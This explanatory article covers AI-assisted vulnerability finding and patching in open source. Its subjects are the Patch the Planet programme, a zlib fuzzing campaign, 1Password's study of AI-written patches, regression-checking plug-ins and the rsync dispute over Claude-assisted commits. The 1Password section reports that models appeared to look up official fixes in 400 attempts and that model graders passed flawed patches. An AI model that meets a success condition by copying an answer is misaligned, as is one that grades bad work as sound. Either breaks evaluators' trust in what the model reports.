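Trail of Bits concluded from the week that "finding the bugs is now the easy part". Its engineers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for fuzzing, variant analysis (looking for bugs similar to known ones) and differential testing (comparing programs that should behave alike). They did weeks or months of manual work in hours. The harder steps now come afterwards, from confirming the finding to coordinating the disclosure.

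As a security consultancy, Trail of Bits sells those steps, so it has a reason to call them the valuable ones. But Stenberg and the kernel's maintainers, who don't sell reviews, had reached much the same view. Finding something to report has become easy, but serious flaws are still not easy to find in heavily examined code such as curl. According to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, his team treated just one of curl's 22 findings as a confirmed vulnerability.

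Trail of Bits recommends that maintainers with too many AI-generated reports start with the duplicates. Even a simple AI tool can compare a new report with the open ones, and it works best when it compares the lines of code involved, since two people may describe the same mistake in different words. The firm says that automating this step removes most of the noise. That is plausible for the kernel, which gets many duplicates, but automation would do little for a project whose reports are mostly wrong but not duplicates.

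False positives and inflated severity are harder to deal with. Without guidance, models tend to rate everything as critical. Trail of Bits has a general tool for checking suspected bugs, fp-check, but found it of limited help. The engineers got much better results when they gave the models a project's own security documentation, threat model and severity criteria. They singled out pyca's documentation as "dramatically effective", but published no before-and-after figures.

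In minical's case, Ana could write that the library must safely handle any invitation a stranger might send, but that a program calling it incorrectly is responsible for the result. She could add that a crash a stranger can cause by email is serious, while one that requires control of the user's computer is an ordinary bug. These two sentences would give a model a basis for treating the crash caused by an overlong title differently from the one caused by a nonsensical call.

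The model also has to find the document. AGENTS.md is a text file that a project keeps with its code to give instructions to AI agents, and many agents read it automatically. Trail of Bits got its most consistent results when such files told the model which documents to consult. A maintainer's guidance can then reach people who would never have read it, if their agent reads it. This doesn't help when somebody pastes a single function into a chatbot, and a sender can still ignore the model's answer.

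Inflated severity was still a problem in November, when a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reported that the team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three were not bugs. The patch suggested for the remaining finding would have created the vulnerability it was meant to fix. The scanner had rated 44 of the 45 as low severity, but it still overstated most of them by classing ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities. curl had also become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, which explains part of the low confirmation rate.

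### What maintainers and critics thought

The maintainers Trail of Bits quotes are delighted. One project had already had a security audit and, in its maintainer's words, "countless people running AI audits", yet the engineers found nine new vulnerabilities in four days. Another maintainer called the reports "light-years ahead of the typical AI slop" and liked that they brought up decades-old design decisions that nobody had written down. Several mention accurate severity ratings and patches that needed only small changes.

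These comments appear on a page that invites other projects to apply, so they are unlikely to include any from disappointed projects. They are still specific enough to be useful, and they give some indication of the work involved for maintainers. One project now has "hundreds of actionable bug reports", and a maintainer of another said it would take "a while to get through them all".

Stenberg's email is more valuable because he wrote it ten days before the launch, for readers of his weekly newsletter. He said the engineer's week "gave us a little more to work on". Apart from the one vulnerability, the findings were unclear documentation, bugs and a few false positives. That is a respectable result for code that other AI tools had been searching for months, but the false positives evidently got past the engineers' review.

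In *OpenAI tackles open source vulnerabilities with Patch the Planet*, Techzine expected the programme to be a much-needed change from Stenberg's earlier experience with AI. The programme made little difference to his workload, because one engineer can't do much in a week about a stream of reports from everyone else. In the same email, Stenberg reported that the number of vulnerabilities waiting for curl's next release had risen from 13 to 18 in a week, and that he would announce the summer pause the following Monday. He later called the pause "possibly our best project decision in a long while".

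Critics outside the programme mostly accepted that it was useful and asked what OpenAI would gain. In *OpenAI veut “patcher la planète” du logiciel libre* (2026), the French technology site Begeek saw a real need for the programme but also read it as a message to the market and a jab at Anthropic, and noted that nobody yet knew how it would work in the long run. *OpenAI Wants to Be the Patch Layer for the Internet* (2026) raised the question of power, or "who gets to fix the software everything else depends on".

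Hyrax's company blog post *AI writes the bug and the patch* (2026) objected that the same kind of model finds the bug and writes the fix. If the model misunderstands the code, the bug report and the fix may both contain the same misunderstanding. The backwards patch that Anthropic's scanner sent to curl shows the danger is real. In Patch the Planet, an engineer and then a maintainer should catch such a patch, and projects can refuse patches altogether, as Go did. But a tired maintainer may well look less closely at a patch from a respected security firm than at one from a stranger.

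### OpenAI's conflict of interest

OpenAI sells the kind of tools that cause the flood of AI submissions. In March, Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both launched automated code-security products within the previous month, while AI submissions were overwhelming popular projects. James Ranson, who maintains the Trickster project, told Axios that smaller teams were "just praying" not to be next. Three months later, OpenAI was offering help with the problem alongside its new products.

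OpenAI says it built the programme to "reduce that burden, not add to it". On its Daybreak page, it says it wants maintainers to benefit from its best models instead of receiving more unvalidated reports. OpenAI could fairly add that other companies' models also find bugs, and that attackers can use those models. Stenberg made a similar point about Anthropic's scanner, saying that if curl hadn't asked for the findings, somebody else would probably have sent them.

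OpenAI intends Codex Security for developers who scan their own code, and curl's team uses it that way. No source shows how many people who sent unchecked reports used OpenAI's products.

The objection still has force when it comes to scale. By June, Codex Security had scanned more than 30,000 codebases, while Patch the Planet had sent engineers to 19 projects. Anyone can point a general-purpose model at any open-source project, but only a few selected projects get an engineer to check the results, so maintainers outside the programme may face the extra reports without the help. OpenAI's commercial motive is a reason to discount the companies' looser claims, such as the claim of hundreds of security issues. But it doesn't make a good patch worse, and the maintainers who merged the patches didn't have to take either company's word for them.

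### Participation by November

The programme later took on work that an engineer couldn't finish in a week. In October, OpenAI announced that Calif had used a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. The security company Wiz had independently found the same flaw and a second one. PHP's maintainers led the repair, and the response took two months.

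OpenAI then proposed a general procedure for flaws that affect many products at once. According to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026), maintainers and researchers first confirm the bug and test a fix, partly by having AI models look for ways around it. Organisations that need time to prepare, such as hosting companies, then get early notice, followed by governments and then a wider group of distributors and operators. The responders keep helping after the fix is public. The maintainers have the final say on who gets early notice.

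On 5 November, Trail of Bits' running tally listed 72 codebases under review and 2,055 reported issues. Engineers had written patches for 679 of these issues. Projects had merged 472 of those patches, and the other 207 were still open. The merge rate was 70%, up from 58% at the launch, although this tally has no category for declined patches either. A project can have several codebases, so there may be fewer than 72 projects.

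The other 1,376 issues, two-thirds of the total, were confirmed but had no patch yet. Some may belong to projects like Go that prefer to write their own fixes. The backlog is good evidence for the firm's claim that repair is now the slow part. The programme was meant to relieve maintainers, but it had found bugs about three times as fast as anyone was writing fixes for them.

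## How the engineers used AI to find and fix bugs

Fuzzing, variant analysis and differential testing are older than LLMs, but they take a lot of preparation, so most open-source projects never used them much. In Patch the Planet, Codex did much of the preparation and the engineers decided which results deserved a maintainer's attention. Fixes were harder to delegate to AI, and in September Trail of Bits argued publicly with the password-manager company 1Password about how good AI-written patches are.

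### Fuzzing, step by step

Suppose Ana wants to fuzz minical, the invented calendar library. She first needs a harness, a small program that passes the fuzzer's data to the function that reads invitations. A library does nothing until another program calls it, and the harness stands in for that program. It has to call minical the way a real mail program would, or the crashes it causes may never happen in real use.

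Next she collects some ordinary invitations as starting examples, called seeds. Minical would reject completely random characters at the first line and never reach the code that copies event titles. The fuzzer makes small changes to a seed, such as deleting a line or replacing a length of 40 with 4,000, then runs minical on the result and records which parts of its code ran. If an input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it further. Over millions of runs, the fuzzer reaches code deeper in the library, although nobody has programmed it with the invitation format.

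Ana also needs a way to notice damage. An event title thousands of characters too long will probably crash minical, but a title one character too long may overwrite something unimportant and leave minical running. Programmers therefore fuzz a version of the code that includes sanitizers, which are extra checks that stop the program as soon as it misuses memory. The fuzzer saves the input that caused the stop, and Ana has to work out whether the same thing could happen in real use.

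A fuzzer takes more work to set up than to run. CERT Polska (2026), Poland's computer emergency response team, describes the many hours of preparation before each run as the technique's one drawback. Someone has to read the documentation and learn to use the library correctly before writing a harness. Researchers at Poland's NASK Cybersecurity Center are building a system in which an LLM supervises that work, sorts the findings and prepares a report for the code's author. Its first campaigns have helped find real vulnerabilities in widely used open-source software, so Trail of Bits is not the only group to succeed with this approach.

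### A day's work on zlib

zlib often decompresses data from untrusted sources, so a memory bug in it can be serious. zlib was also a hard place to find new bugs, because people had already reviewed the code very thoroughly and OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects, already covered it.

Trail of Bits engineers gave GPT-5.5-Cyber the goal of finding a class of bugs that is especially dangerous in compression libraries, according to Samuels's field report of 2 July. This appears to be the same goal that the firm's June announcement describes as finding remotely exploitable bugs, which an attacker could use without access to the victim's computer. The engineers didn't tell the model how to look. Earlier models given the same goal tended to read the code and flag whatever looked suspicious, with mediocre results. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a fuzzing campaign instead,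 on the grounds that reading was a poor use of its budget.

The model compiled zlib with two sanitizers, one to detect memory errors and one to detect operations whose results C leaves undefined. It took ideas for seeds from zlib's existing tests of unusual cases. Then it wrote harnesses for a dozen entry points, the places where a program can pass data into the library. Some were zlib's main decompression functions, and others were in lesser-known add-ons that come with it. The model also compiled zlib with several optional settings so that the fuzzer could test code that the default version leaves out.

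The existing OSS-Fuzz harness passed random data to zlib's functions for compressed files. The most successful harness, from GPT-5.5-Cyber, also imitated backpressure, which happens when the operating system can't take data as fast as a program writes it. For example, a program might try to write 1,000 bytes when the system will accept only 300. The library then has to keep track of the other 700 and continue correctly later. The new harness found bugs in such states, which are normal for zlib but can't be reached with random data alone.

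Early on, the model also found a crash that it didn't report. zlib's inflateBack function crashes if the calling program doesn't supply another function that it needs. A program is extraordinarily unlikely to call zlib this way, as with the nonsensical call that crashed minical. The model recorded the crash as unreachable and went on to find several higher-impact issues. According to Trail of Bits, weaker models tend to report crashes like this one.

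Those issues were still going through coordinated disclosure when the report appeared. Trail of Bits described how the model had worked but did not give the number or severity of the bugs, so in July outsiders could not judge how much they mattered. The company promised to publish the harness and findings once zlib had released fixes.

In its June announcement, Trail of Bits estimated that one of its fuzzing experts would have needed two to three weeks to do the same work by hand, compared with less than one working day for the model. The firm didn't say how it arrived at the estimate or give an expert the same task for comparison. The estimate is plausible, since the firm builds fuzzing campaigns for a living, and many hours of preparation for each of a dozen entry points could easily add up to a couple of weeks. But it compares elapsed time, not staff costs, and leaves out any time the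 engineers spent writing the goal and checking the results.

### Goals and success conditions

The engineers gave Codex the zlib task with a command called /goal, which sets an open-ended objective and lets the agent work on its own until it meets a success condition. A long job produces more text than a model can process at once, so Codex periodically replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, and early instructions can easily get lost. /goal keeps the objective in force through each summary. Trail of Bits credits the combination of this feature and the model for how little supervision the zlib run needed.

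The wording of the success condition matters because the agent will stop at the first result that meets it, or keep producing results of the wrong kind. If Ana asked for "a crash in minical", the agent could crash it with the nonsensical call and finish in minutes. She would do better to ask for an invitation that a stranger could send and that causes a sanitizer to report a memory error when a program calls minical as documented. She could also require the same result on a fresh copy of minical, and state that error messages about malformed invitations don't count, since minical is supposed to reject such invitations. These rules give the agent a reason to discard weak findings and keep looking.

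Trail of Bits attributes the value of the zlib work to automation and a strict definition of a reportable finding. It warns that without such rules, an agent will confidently report many false findings, including invalid uses of the library and errors that the library is meant to return. The firm also says the model must be capable enough to apply the rules. That is probably right, but the report covers only one campaign, which isn't enough to tell how much of the success came from the model and how much from the rules. The engineers later described their techniques for /goal in another field report and included their prompts, so other people can at least try them.

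The need for good rules also complicates the zlib report's boldest claim, that the expertise barrier protecting most software from custom fuzzing campaigns "is gone". A skilled researcher can examine far more code if setting up each target takes a day instead of weeks. But the zlib campaign is weaker evidence about beginners, because a firm of security experts wrote the goal and knew what a valid call and a serious bug looked like. OpenAI also restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted users.

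Still, attackers need less judgement than maintainers do because they can discard false leads, whereas false reports sent to curl waste its maintainers' time. It would therefore be unwise for a project to assume that inexperienced attackers can't use these tools. Trail of Bits recommends that projects run such campaigns before attackers do, and that advice holds even if the company's claim about beginners is premature.

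### Looking for relatives of old bugs

When Tomas reviewed Ana's fix for event titles and found the same check missing from the code for locations, he was doing variant analysis, which means using a known vulnerability to look for similar ones. A known vulnerability is a good clue because programmers repeat mistakes. They copy code from one place to another, or misunderstand a rule and apply the misunderstanding everywhere.

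The work starts with an old CVE and the change that fixed it. A researcher compares the code before and after the fix to identify the mistake, which in minical was using a length from untrusted input without checking it. The researcher then searches for the same mistake elsewhere in the project or in another project that does a similar job. A match may not be a bug, because another part of the code may already have checked the length, so the researcher has to build an input to test whether the bug occurs.

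A text search can find copies of the faulty lines, but it will miss the same mistake written differently. LLMs are useful because they can compare what two pieces of code do. Trail of Bits says Codex took a day to build a simple pipeline for testing historical CVEs, and that the pipeline found new issues with "almost exclusively high-signal output". The firm published a diagram of the pipeline in June but no count of suspected bugs, confirmed bugs or false positives, so readers can't verify that description.

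Variant analysis should produce fewer false positives than a general search, because the old CVE shows that the maintainers have already accepted this kind of mistake as a vulnerability. But it only finds bugs similar to ones already found. The backpressure bugs in zlib came from a different kind of search, in which the model tested a state that the existing harness had never reached.

### Comparing programs that should agree

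Fuzzers are good at finding crashes, but many security bugs don't cause them. A program that accepts a forged certificate, for example, keeps running normally. To notice the mistake, a tester has to know that the program should have rejected the certificate.

Differential testing avoids this problem by giving the same input to two or more programs that follow the same standard. If their outputs differ, at least one program is wrong or the standard is unclear. The tester doesn't need to know the correct output in advance and only has to investigate the differences. The method suits cryptography well because many libraries implement the same published algorithms, and several of them were taking part in Patch the Planet.

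The engineers used Codex to compare these libraries and pick out differences that mattered. They found an issue in pyca's implementation of AES-GCM, a widely used encryption method that also lets the recipient detect tampering. They also found several issues involving X.509, the standard format for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. A certificate contains a name, a public key, dates and many optional fields, and the rules for checking it are long, so two careful programmers can easily reach different results. Programmers can disagree over something as small as whether to allow a serial number of zero, the subject of one of the Go issues from the first week.

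When libraries give different results, the cause isn't always a vulnerability. The standard may allow both results, or one library may enforce a rule that others deliberately ignore to support old certificates. An engineer still has to read the standard and decide which library is correct. If two libraries share the same mistake, comparing them won't reveal it.

Outsiders can check these results more easily than the zlib findings. Trail of Bits linked to the AES-GCM issue in its announcement and planned to add the X.509 cases to x509-limbo, a public collection of tests for certificate checking. Developers could then run those cases against any library, including ones the engineers never examined. OpenAI lists differential-testing systems, fuzzing harnesses and pipelines for old CVEs among the reusable products of the first sprint. These tools may prove more valuable than the bugs found that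 week if maintainers keep running them.

### 1Password's test of AI-written patches

An agent looking for a bug can stop once it has a convincing crash, but a patch has to prevent the crash, close any other route to the same bug and leave everything users rely on unchanged. In August, 1Password published a large test of how often patches written by AI models meet all three requirements.

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on six vulnerabilities in open-source software, including the Linux kernel, Chrome and the mail server Exim. Fixing each one required changes in several places, and all were recent enough that the models probably hadn't seen the official fixes in training. Each model made 540 attempts at every vulnerability, for a total of 6,480. The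 researchers varied the working environment and the instructions, some of which gave the wrong cause or suggested the wrong repair.

They excluded 400 attempts in which a model appeared to have looked up the official fix. This shows how a success condition can go wrong, since an agent that has to produce a working patch can succeed by copying one.

Of the other 6,080 patches, 26.0% fixed the vulnerability cleanly. Another 20.1% fixed it but also changed something they shouldn't have, for instance by rejecting valid input. The remaining 53.9% left the vulnerability open, introduced a new one, or both. The researchers had expected a success rate above 67%. The rate was 31% even when the instructions contained only correct information, and 15% when they contained wrong information.

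More than a third of the patches that worked were also fragile, and 1Password counts only 17% of all the patches as robust. One of the six vulnerabilities was in Spring AI, a toolkit for adding AI features to Java programs, where text from a user could reach a component that evaluated it as code. The models often tried to neutralise dangerous characters in the text, but an attacker may find others that the patch doesn't cover. The proper repair was to replace the component with a restricted version.

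These are poor results, but they come from just six bugs. Running each bug through a model hundreds of times gives a precise success rate for that bug but little information about others. Success rates varied widely among the six, so a different selection could have had a very different average. The researchers also deliberately chose complex repairs, whereas many security fixes are closer to Ana's three lines. They kept the models' default settings and capped the cost, and after criticism the company acknowledged that these constraints may have limited what the tools could do.

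Trail of Bits responded on 15 September with a post arguing that the benchmark "misrepresents AI patching". The firm offered data from its consulting work and from Patch the Planet on patches written by people and by agents. It was not neutral, because OpenAI was paying it to produce AI-assisted patches.

A harsher attack, on the grading, came from flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026). The blog post is hostile, but it takes its main figures from 1Password's own paper. The models under test had also graded the patches, and their grades matched the researchers' review only 65.9% of the time. For the Linux vulnerability, the graders treated the maintainers' first fix as the correct answer, but that fix contained a small counting error, which the maintainers corrected in the next change. The models made the same error in 248 of 783 patches (32%), and the graders noticed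 it in only 24 of those.

A grader that overlooks bad patches inflates the success rate, so the true rate for the Linux bug was probably lower than the reported one. For the Chrome bug, about 40% of the patches with the right general design moved the vulnerability elsewhere instead of removing it, and the graders passed many of these too. The criticism is a good reason not to treat 26.0% as an exact figure, but it doesn't show that unsupervised patches are usually sound.

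The blog's charge of deliberate deception is weaker, because the researchers described the grading problems in their paper and released all 6,480 patches. The count of 248 may be the most reliable number in the dispute, because it comes from comparing code directly, without an AI grader, and anyone can repeat the comparison with the released files.

The two accounts also differ on how much correct guidance helps. flyingpenguin gives a success rate of 65.0% with correct guidance, while 1Password's page gives 31%, and neither explains the difference. Both put the rate with wrong guidance at about 15%. Either way, maintainers benefit from confirming the cause of a bug before asking a model to fix it.

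1Password's study didn't compare the models with human programmers. The kernel developers' first fix shows that experts make mistakes on these bugs too. flyingpenguin adds that freenginx's maintainers rejected a Trail of Bits patch in favour of their own, and that their replacement let a client crash the server. Two examples can't establish how often people get security fixes wrong, so nobody can tell from this dispute whether the models did worse than a typical programmer would have.

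Other tests have given better results. *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) is by Team Atlanta, which competed against Trail of Bits in DARPA's contest. The best agents the team tried in early 2026 correctly fixed about 45 of 63 crashes (71%), compared with 33 for the 2025 baseline. The team ran each setup only once, so small differences mean little, but 63 bugs are a much broader sample than six.

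Passing automated tests is also a lower standard than satisfying a maintainer. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that maintainers would have declined roughly half of the AI-written pull requests that passed a standard benchmark's tests. The agents that wrote them dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike contributors to Patch the Planet, could not revise their work after feedback.

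### Regressions in the firm's own patches

The September post disclosed that some Patch the Planet patches introduced regressions, defects that break something that used to work. Trail of Bits then reviewed every patch its engineers had written and maintainers had merged. In October, Trail of Bits (2026) reported 21 confirmed regressions in more than 130 merged pull requests. Sixteen affected how the software worked, one made it slower, and four caused problems building or testing it. None broke a security protection.

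That is at most about one regression for every six pull requests. The rate is uncomfortable for a programme run by security specialists, and Trail of Bits deserves credit for publishing it. The engineer and the maintainer had each reviewed and approved these patches without catching the defects.

An agent looked for possible regressions in each patch and tried to demonstrate them by running the software before and after the change. An engineer then checked its results. One run produced 58 candidates, of which 21 were real. The true number may well be higher, because another run would take a different approach and produce more candidates. The patches are public, so other researchers could repeat the search.

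The firm's figures look far better than 1Password's, but they measure different things.

| Source | Patches | Who judged them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password | 6,080 attempts at six complex bugs | Mainly the models under test | 26.0% clean fixes |
| Team Atlanta | 63 crashes, one run per setup | Team Atlanta | About 71% correct for the best setups |
| METR | Pull requests that had passed a benchmark's tests | Project maintainers | About half unfit to merge |
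| Trail of Bits | More than 130 merged pull requests | An agent, then the firm's engineers | 21 regressions |

1Password counted everything the models produced, including attempts an engineer would have discarded within minutes, while Trail of Bits counted only patches that had passed review. Trail of Bits also looked only for new damage, not for vulnerabilities that a patch had failed to close. A model could fail three times out of four in 1Password's test and still help an engineer produce the patches that Trail of Bits counted. 1Password concludes that AI-written patches need expert human review, which is how Patch the Planet works. It is still unclear how much of an expert's time each good patch takes, and neither side's patch-quality figures measure this.

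### What the two plugins check

Trail of Bits released two plug-ins for coding agents along with its October review. The first, patching-bugs, reproduces a reported bug, writes a fix and tests it. The second, regression-hunt, looks for anything the fix may have broken. The firm based them on the merged patches and on thousands of its engineers' Codex sessions.

Both plug-ins require a demonstration on a running copy of the software, through the same interfaces a real user would use. If an agent can't produce one, the result is inconclusive, however persuasive the agent's reasoning. Anthropic had similarly advised 1Password that people should verify patches by running the code, not only by inspecting it.

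For minical, patching-bugs would run three tests with the overlong invitation. The original version has to crash, and the repaired version has to reject the file safely. Then the agent removes the repair, and minical has to crash again. The last test is needed because the agent might have changed something besides the code, such as the test file or a setting. If minical no longer crashes without the repair, something else stopped the crash.

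A bad patch can still pass all three tests, such as one that rejects only titles of exactly 4,000 characters. So patching-bugs instructs the agent to identify the security rule that the bug violated and restore it. In minical, the rule is never to copy more data than the available memory can hold, and an agent that applied it throughout the code would also protect the event's location. The same instruction would push an agent towards replacing Spring AI's unsafe component instead of filtering characters. Trail of Bits was still building an evaluation of patching-bugs in October, so there was no evidence yet that agents reliably follow the instruction or that patching-bugs produces better patches.

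regression-hunt starts with the changed lines and traces which other parts of the program use them, until it reaches something a user can do. It lists what might have broken and tries to show each failure on a running copy. A second agent then repeats the demonstration without having seen the first agent's conversation, and a final step decides whether the evidence is good enough. A bug that existed before the patch doesn't count as a regression, and neither does an incomplete fix.

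The fresh agent partly answers Hyrax's objection that a model may repeat its own misunderstanding when it checks its own work. A fresh agent won't repeat an error just because it appeared earlier in the conversation. But if both agents run on the same model, they may still share a blind spot, as the graders in 1Password's study apparently did with the kernel bug.

Trail of Bits compared regression-hunt with an ordinary Codex agent told to "review the PR for regressions". The plug-in produced 25% fewer false positives, with a 95% confidence interval of 14% to 38%. Its findings were also less conclusive, and it classed some of the 21 known regressions as borderline because it hadn't gathered enough evidence. The firm didn't say how many, which matters because a tool can reduce false alarms by reporting less.

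The test probably also overstates the plug-in's performance, because the review that supplied the 21 regressions guided the plug-in's design. A better test would use patches the developers hadn't studied, preferably from projects outside the programme. Both plug-ins are publicly available, so maintainers can run such a test on their own past mistakes.

As with triage, the tools work best when they have the project's own threat model, which regression-hunt passes to every agent. Trail of Bits also asks maintainers for a second document that explains how to build and test the project, how large a fix should be and where it belongs in the code. For GPAC, a multimedia project in the programme, the firm's engineers wrote the threat model and patching instructions themselves. Maintainers outside the programme can use the same free tools, but someone on the project needs time to write those documents.

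## Open-source projects split over AI-written code

A month before Patch the Planet began, AI-assisted security work on rsync caused a public fight over regressions. The program copies files between computers and skips whatever hasn't changed. Heaton (2026) points out in *The tool in your backups nobody patches* that many businesses depend on rsync without having chosen it, because it comes inside backup products. The rsync maintainer had used Claude, and some users blamed Claude when their backups stopped working.

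### The founder returns to rsync

Andrew Tridgell co-created rsync in the 1990s and handed it to Wayne Davison around 2002. In April 2024 Davison announced that he was stepping back and that Tridgell had agreed to return. Dwyer writes in *Go Hug an Open Source Maintainer (and is Rsync Slop Now?)* that most people considered rsync finished by then, but outsiders were reporting more and more vulnerabilities. Six became public in January 2025, one with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. In the year before the dispute, Tridgell made 110 of about 130 commits, and many of them named Claude as co-author.

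The first complaints came before anything broke. In March, DeVault (2026) wrote "So apparently rsync is slop now" in *tar*, a blog post that showed readers how to copy files with an older tool instead.

On 20 May Tridgell released version 3.4.3, which fixed six more vulnerabilities. Outside researchers had reported five, and he found the sixth while following up one of theirs (Tridgell, 2026, *rsync 3.4.3 released*). Two of the six involved a race between a check and an action. For example, when someone uploaded a file to a server's shared folder, rsync checked that the destination was inside that folder and then opened it. Between those two steps, an attacker with an account on the server could replace a subfolder with a symbolic link, a pointer to another place on the disk. rsync would then write the file wherever the link led. Only servers with a non-default setting were exposed.

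Tridgell's fix had the operating system refuse any path that led outside the permitted area. But some people who make incremental backups tell rsync to compare today's files with an earlier copy, and they may give its location as "../yesterday", where the two dots mean "go up one level". On servers with the affected setting, the stricter check rejected such paths even when rsync was allowed to use the folder.

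### The protest and the forks

Jeremiah Fieldhaven complained on Mastodon that rsync 3.4.3 had broken incremental backups, and noted "36 commits by tridge and claude" since version 3.4.1. On 30 May somebody opened an issue titled "Please Do Not Vibe Fuck Up This Software" on rsync's GitHub page, containing only a screenshot of the Mastodon post. Vibe coding is slang for accepting AI-written code without reading it properly. The issue had drawn 329 comments by the time Purslane (2026) wrote *Did Claude Increase Bugs in rsync?*. Some were thoughtful, but one user posted drawings of themselves strangling the person responsible for the "vibecoded commits".

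Other critics made forks, copies developed separately from the original. LINUX Unplugged's *Harshing rsync's Vibe* (2026), a podcast episode from 31 May, links to rsync-nai, which starts just before the first commit that obviously involved an LLM. Another fork, announced on Hacker News as *Show HN*, started from version 3.4.1. A commenter asked whether there were "any plans to fix open security issues in that version".

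That question is a serious problem for the forks. All six vulnerabilities that Tridgell fixed in May affect 3.4.2 and earlier, so a copy of 3.4.1 contains them. The fork's owner would have to write new fixes or accept some of the AI-assisted work that the fork was meant to avoid.

Some people suggested openrsync, a separate program from the OpenBSD project. Tridgell replied that it failed 85 of the 98 tests in his new test suite. The tests were written for rsync, so some of the failures may just reflect features openrsync doesn't have.

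### Tridgell's reply and the bug counts

Tridgell answered his critics in a post called "rsync and outrage". Linuxiac's *Rsync 3.4.3 Regressions Trigger Debate Over AI-Assisted Code* quotes his account of replacing the old test suite with one in Python. He designed the new suite, had Claude do "the grunt work", cross-checked the results with Codex and Gemini, and reviewed every part himself. He said he was being as cautious "as I can be given my desire to be sailing". He admitted that 3.4.3, in which he had put security first, had broken some valid but unusual uses, which neither the old tests nor his manual checks covered.

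The Hacker News commenter mort96 said the focus on tests understated Claude's role, having found Claude named as co-author on ordinary code changes too. Another commenter, amluto, said he had written the Linux function that the security fix relies on. He found further bugs and suspected that Claude had added unnecessary handling of the two dots for consistency. He didn't really blame Tridgell, because someone talking with a model easily misses its bad assumptions unless they reread the code as if a stranger had sent it.

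Purslane tried to settle the matter by counting the bugs in every rsync release since version 2.4.6 and dividing by the number of commits.

| Release | Bugs | Commits | Commits with Claude | Bugs per 10 commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4.0 | 6 | 60 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3.4.1 | 102 | 9 | 0 | 113.33 |
| 3.4.2 | 4 | 50 | 9 | 0.80 |
| 3.4.3 | 23 | 34 | 28 | 6.76 |

Nine of the 35 earlier releases had a higher rate than 3.4.3, and Purslane concluded that the Claude releases were statistically indistinguishable from the rest.

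The method can't support that conclusion. Purslane assigned most bugs to whichever release was newest when somebody reported them. Version 3.4.1 came out a day after 3.4.0, so Purslane probably counted 3.4.0's bugs against it, as a commenter noted under logicprog's Hacker News post of the analysis. Together, the two releases had about 16 bugs per 10 commits. Version 3.4.1 also remained the newest for more than a year, whereas 3.4.3 had been out for only a few weeks when Purslane counted its bugs, though hundreds of angry people were looking for faults in it. Another commenter, runarberg, added that failing to find a difference with only two releases doesn't show that there is none.

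The bug counts therefore don't show whether Claude made rsync worse. A programmer working without AI could have written the same overly strict check. AI probably contributed to the regressions at least indirectly, because AI-assisted researchers were reporting more vulnerabilities, so Tridgell had to change more code in a hurry.

### What happened to rsync afterwards

On 8 June, in *rsync 3.4.4 released, regression fixes*, Tridgell apologised for the regressions (Tridgell, 2026). Version 3.4.4 fixed them, and he backported the fixes to two older versions. He also started a mailing list of trusted testers to try the next security release before the public got it.

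Version 3.5.0 followed on 13 August with 33 security fixes, and each fix has a test that fails on the old code. In the release notes, the project thanks Filipe Casal of Trail of Bits, who worked with it through Patch the Planet, for a "huge trove of valuable tests and security reports". Casal found and fixed one of the 33 flaws, which let anyone connecting to an rsync server choose how many parallel workers it used for compression. A request for 256 created 257 on a single connection. rsync now limits the number to eight.

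That option was new in 3.4.2, so this flaw doesn't affect the forks from 3.4.1. But another of the 33 flaws, which lets an attacker crash a connection, does affect them, because it is also in 3.4.1 and versions as old as 3.2.7.

In September, the person who packages rsync for Debian, a widely used version of Linux, updated rsync in Debian's current stable release to 3.5.0 instead of backporting 33 separate fixes. Sibaud (2026), in *Debian, IA, vibe coding & rsync*, notes that somebody had asked Debian in May to consider going back to an rsync version from before the LLM commits.

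### Projects that refuse AI-written code

Several projects tightened their rules around the time of the rsync dispute. According to LINUX Unplugged's notes for that week, Flathub, an app store for Linux, had barred AI from submitted apps and from the submission process. The notes also list a no-AI policy at the programming language Zig and new restrictions at GNOME Circle, a collection of desktop apps. QEMU, which lets one computer imitate another, was instead preparing to allow some AI-generated contributions.

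GCC, a collection of compilers that turn source code into runnable programs, announced its policy on 29 July because of concerns about copyright. Under GCC's *AI Policy*, maintainers decline any "legally significant" contribution that contains LLM output or derives from it. It's FOSS puts the threshold at around 15 lines, the length at which the wider GNU project considers copyright to apply. According to Linuxiac's *GCC Adopts Policy Rejecting Significant AI-Generated Code*, someone who has an LLM write a function and then rewrites it by hand still can't submit it.

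GCC's maintainers may still accept smaller AI-generated changes and test cases. The exception for tests fits the reason for the rule, since a project can delete a doubtful test without touching the compiler. The policy applies only "for the time being".

### Projects that accept it under conditions

LLVM, another compiler project, accepts AI-assisted work. Its main concern is "extractive" contributions, which take reviewers more effort than they are worth. Maintainers can paste in a standard reply to ask the contributor to justify such a change, and LLVM advises contributors to make these changes smaller or simpler. GCC and LLVM make much the same kind of software, so that can't explain why their rules differ.

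In August, Nelson (2026) announced in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* that five teams in the Rust programming language project had adopted a policy on LLM use for its main code repository. Nelson, who wrote the original version of the policy, stressed that it is not the project's official stance on LLMs. Rudra (2026) reports in *AI Can No Longer Rampage Through Rust's Code Repo* that contributors may use LLMs to analyse code, but may submit AI-written code only as part of a narrow experiment and must disclose it. In the *LLM Usage Policy*, the teams concede that many of the clauses are unenforceable and tell reviewers that it isn't their job "to play detective".

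They reached agreement partly by limiting what people could discuss. The rules for commenting on the draft, reproduced in *Add an LLM policy for rust-lang/rust* (DeVault, 2026), barred comments about the environment, copyright and long-term social effects, as well as moral judgements of people who use LLMs. That may have kept the discussion manageable, but it excluded some of the critics' main reasons for objecting.

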